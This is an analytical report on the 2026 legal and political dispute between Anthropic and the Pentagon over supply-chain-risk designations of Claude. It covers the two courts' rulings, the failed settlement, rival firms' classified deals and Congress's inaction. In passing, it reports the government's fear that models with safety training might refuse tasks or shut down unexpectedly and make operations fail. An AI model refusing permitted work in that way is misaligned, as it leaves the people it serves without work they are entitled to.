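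At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

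The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk under the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the retaliation claim. It took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to the Reuters report in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

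The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. Section 3252 requires a risk from an adversary. The 2018 act refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the government can more easily apply it to an American company that means no harm. The Pentagon had also told the appeals court in a filing before the ruling that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the different statutes cannot explain why Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and the appeals court did not, since both designations arose from the same events.

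The majority's fear of a sudden shutdown is hard to reconcile with the evidence before Lin. Anthropic cannot reach the model, so a clause in its contract cannot let the company switch it off. Claude might refuse a task because of its training, but so might any model with safety training, including OpenAI's. OpenAI also says it runs and updates its own filters on the Pentagon's network. If the risk of unexpected refusals justifies a designation, OpenAI is at least as exposed to one as Anthropic, and only the Pentagon's goodwill currently protects it.

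CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for computer and communications firms, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. The association had supported Anthropic in the case, as had 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. The employees of OpenAI and Google who had supported Anthropic in California also filed a brief in Washington. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, Thayer's.

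On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

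Two legal commentators thought Anthropic had a case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, wrote that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. He expected the court to rehear this one. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

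| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
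| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

### Anthropic's standing with the government

Anthropic has won back much of its access to the civilian government but not to the Pentagon. Lin's August ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. A contractor may therefore use Claude for its other customers, but the section 4713 designation still bars it from using Claude in its work for the Pentagon.

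After Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," both at the department and for the companies that supply it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the law, since Lin had no power over the designation that was before the other court. No ruling could have made the Pentagon keep Claude anyway. MeriTalk reports that in June Michael said the department's move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete.

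Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. But its annualised revenue more than tripled between early March and July.

The government tried, at least briefly, to settle with Anthropic. Michael and Amodei had been exchanging drafts since December. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was "running out of time". The same day, The Information published Amodei's memo attacking both OpenAI and the Pentagon, which probably hurt the talks. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

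The email complicates both sides' accounts of the dispute. Michael was close to a contract with a company he had called "a hostile party" two days earlier. In the August order, Lin treated this as evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage. But the email also suggests that Anthropic might have found wording it could accept, even after the public insults. Without the draft, outsiders cannot tell which side had changed its position.

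A new product improved Anthropic's relations with the White House. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which deploys its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos around then.

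If the reports are correct, one part of the Pentagon, the NSA, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was removing the company's older ones. Officials may have thought the benefits for cyber defence justified an exception, but making one is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might poison its software.

The administration was divided over what to do about Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on 3 September that the Pentagon was standing by the designation despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. OpenAI had asked the government to resolve things with Anthropic, and parts of the government seem to have done so, but not the Pentagon, the only part that had signed OpenAI's contract.

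### Agreements with other companies

The Pentagon came to terms more easily with Anthropic's competitors. xAI agreed to classified use in the last week of February, a few days before OpenAI. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon then quickly reached follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to bring onto classified networks the tools these companies had been developing since 2025. On 1 May the Pentagon signed more classified-network deals with OpenAI and six other companies, but not with Anthropic.

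These agreements do not show whether other companies received OpenAI's terms. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, so the newer agreements presumably share that standard. The more valuable parts of OpenAI's deal, as the company describes it, are control over its safety stack, the March wording on purchased data and the exclusion of intelligence agencies. A competitor could have signed for "all lawful purposes" without receiving any of these terms.

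The papers released for Google and xAI contain no section like OpenAI's "System Oversight". Either company's classified-network agreement could contain one, but The Intercept was still waiting for those agreements in September. Even if one does, it may be impossible to compare it with OpenAI's section, because the government blacked that out.

The Pentagon had a reason to offer every company the same terms. Michael wanted several interchangeable suppliers, and different restrictions on each model would make it harder to swap one for another. But the same reasoning would lead the Pentagon to prefer the weakest limits that all the companies would accept. A company that joined later also had less bargaining power than OpenAI did on 27 February, when the Pentagon was losing Claude and needed a replacement.

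Google signed even though hundreds of its employees had backed the February letter against the Pentagon's demands. These employees were in a weaker position than those who had campaigned against Project Maven in 2018. In 2025 Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, so staff could no longer accuse it of breaking a written promise.

The deal may have helped calm the dispute, if that meant getting most AI companies to work with the Pentagon without a public fight. It gave competitors an example of a company that accepted the lawful-use standard and still claimed to have red lines. The treatment of Anthropic probably did at least as much, since it showed every supplier what could happen if it refused. But signing for fear of a designation does not resolve a company's differences with the Pentagon.

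### The working group

On 2 March OpenAI wrote that it expected the Pentagon's planned working group with AI companies and cloud providers to be "an important forum" for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

OpenAI presented the group as one of the gains of the amended deal, but after nine months there is no public sign that it has met. Nobody has published a list of members, an agenda or a report, so outsiders cannot judge it. It may have met in private, as groups that discuss classified work often do.

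OpenAI described the group as a forum for the leading AI companies, which would normally include Anthropic, so its membership would be a good test of whether the dispute had ended. Even if the group was active, it could only advise the Pentagon unless its members wrote what they agreed into their contracts.

### Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over both uses by passing a law, which would apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplied its models, but it has made little progress. A House committee rejected an amendment on the issue by 25 to 16. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported, but they would become law only if both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it, or if two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. Trump's June memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers" to the use of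 autonomous weapons, which suggests that he would resist strict limits.

Limits on surveillance have drawn more support across party lines. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, it would have addressed many of Amodei's fears about purchased data without any company having to negotiate over them.

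Until Congress acts, the limits on the Pentagon come from several sources of very different strength.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contract | The Pentagon and the supplier | The supplier, mainly by ending the contract | Applies to one company's models |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Allows waivers, and is due to be rewritten |
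| The Fourth Amendment | In practice, the courts | Someone with standing to sue | No court has ruled on the Pentagon's bulk purchases of data |
| A statute | Congress and the president | Courts, and Congress through its control of spending | None specifically covers AI weapons or AI analysis of purchased data |

If Congress banned a use, the ban would also limit contracts that companies have already signed. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", so it would stop permitting that use without renegotiation, as would the contract of any other supplier that had accepted the standard. The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that this standard leaves the decision to lawmakers and applies it to all companies equally. But that depends on Congress acting, and it has so far left the Pentagon to set most of the rules on these two uses.

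Congress can also require the department to report to it, but the Anthropic case shows the limits of reporting. Section 3252 requires the secretary to notify committees of a designation and explain the reasons. Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. A court examined the omission only because Anthropic knew about the designation and could afford to sue. An American whose phone records turned up in a classified search would probably never find out, so enforcing a law against such searches would require an inspector or a committee with the power to look for violations.
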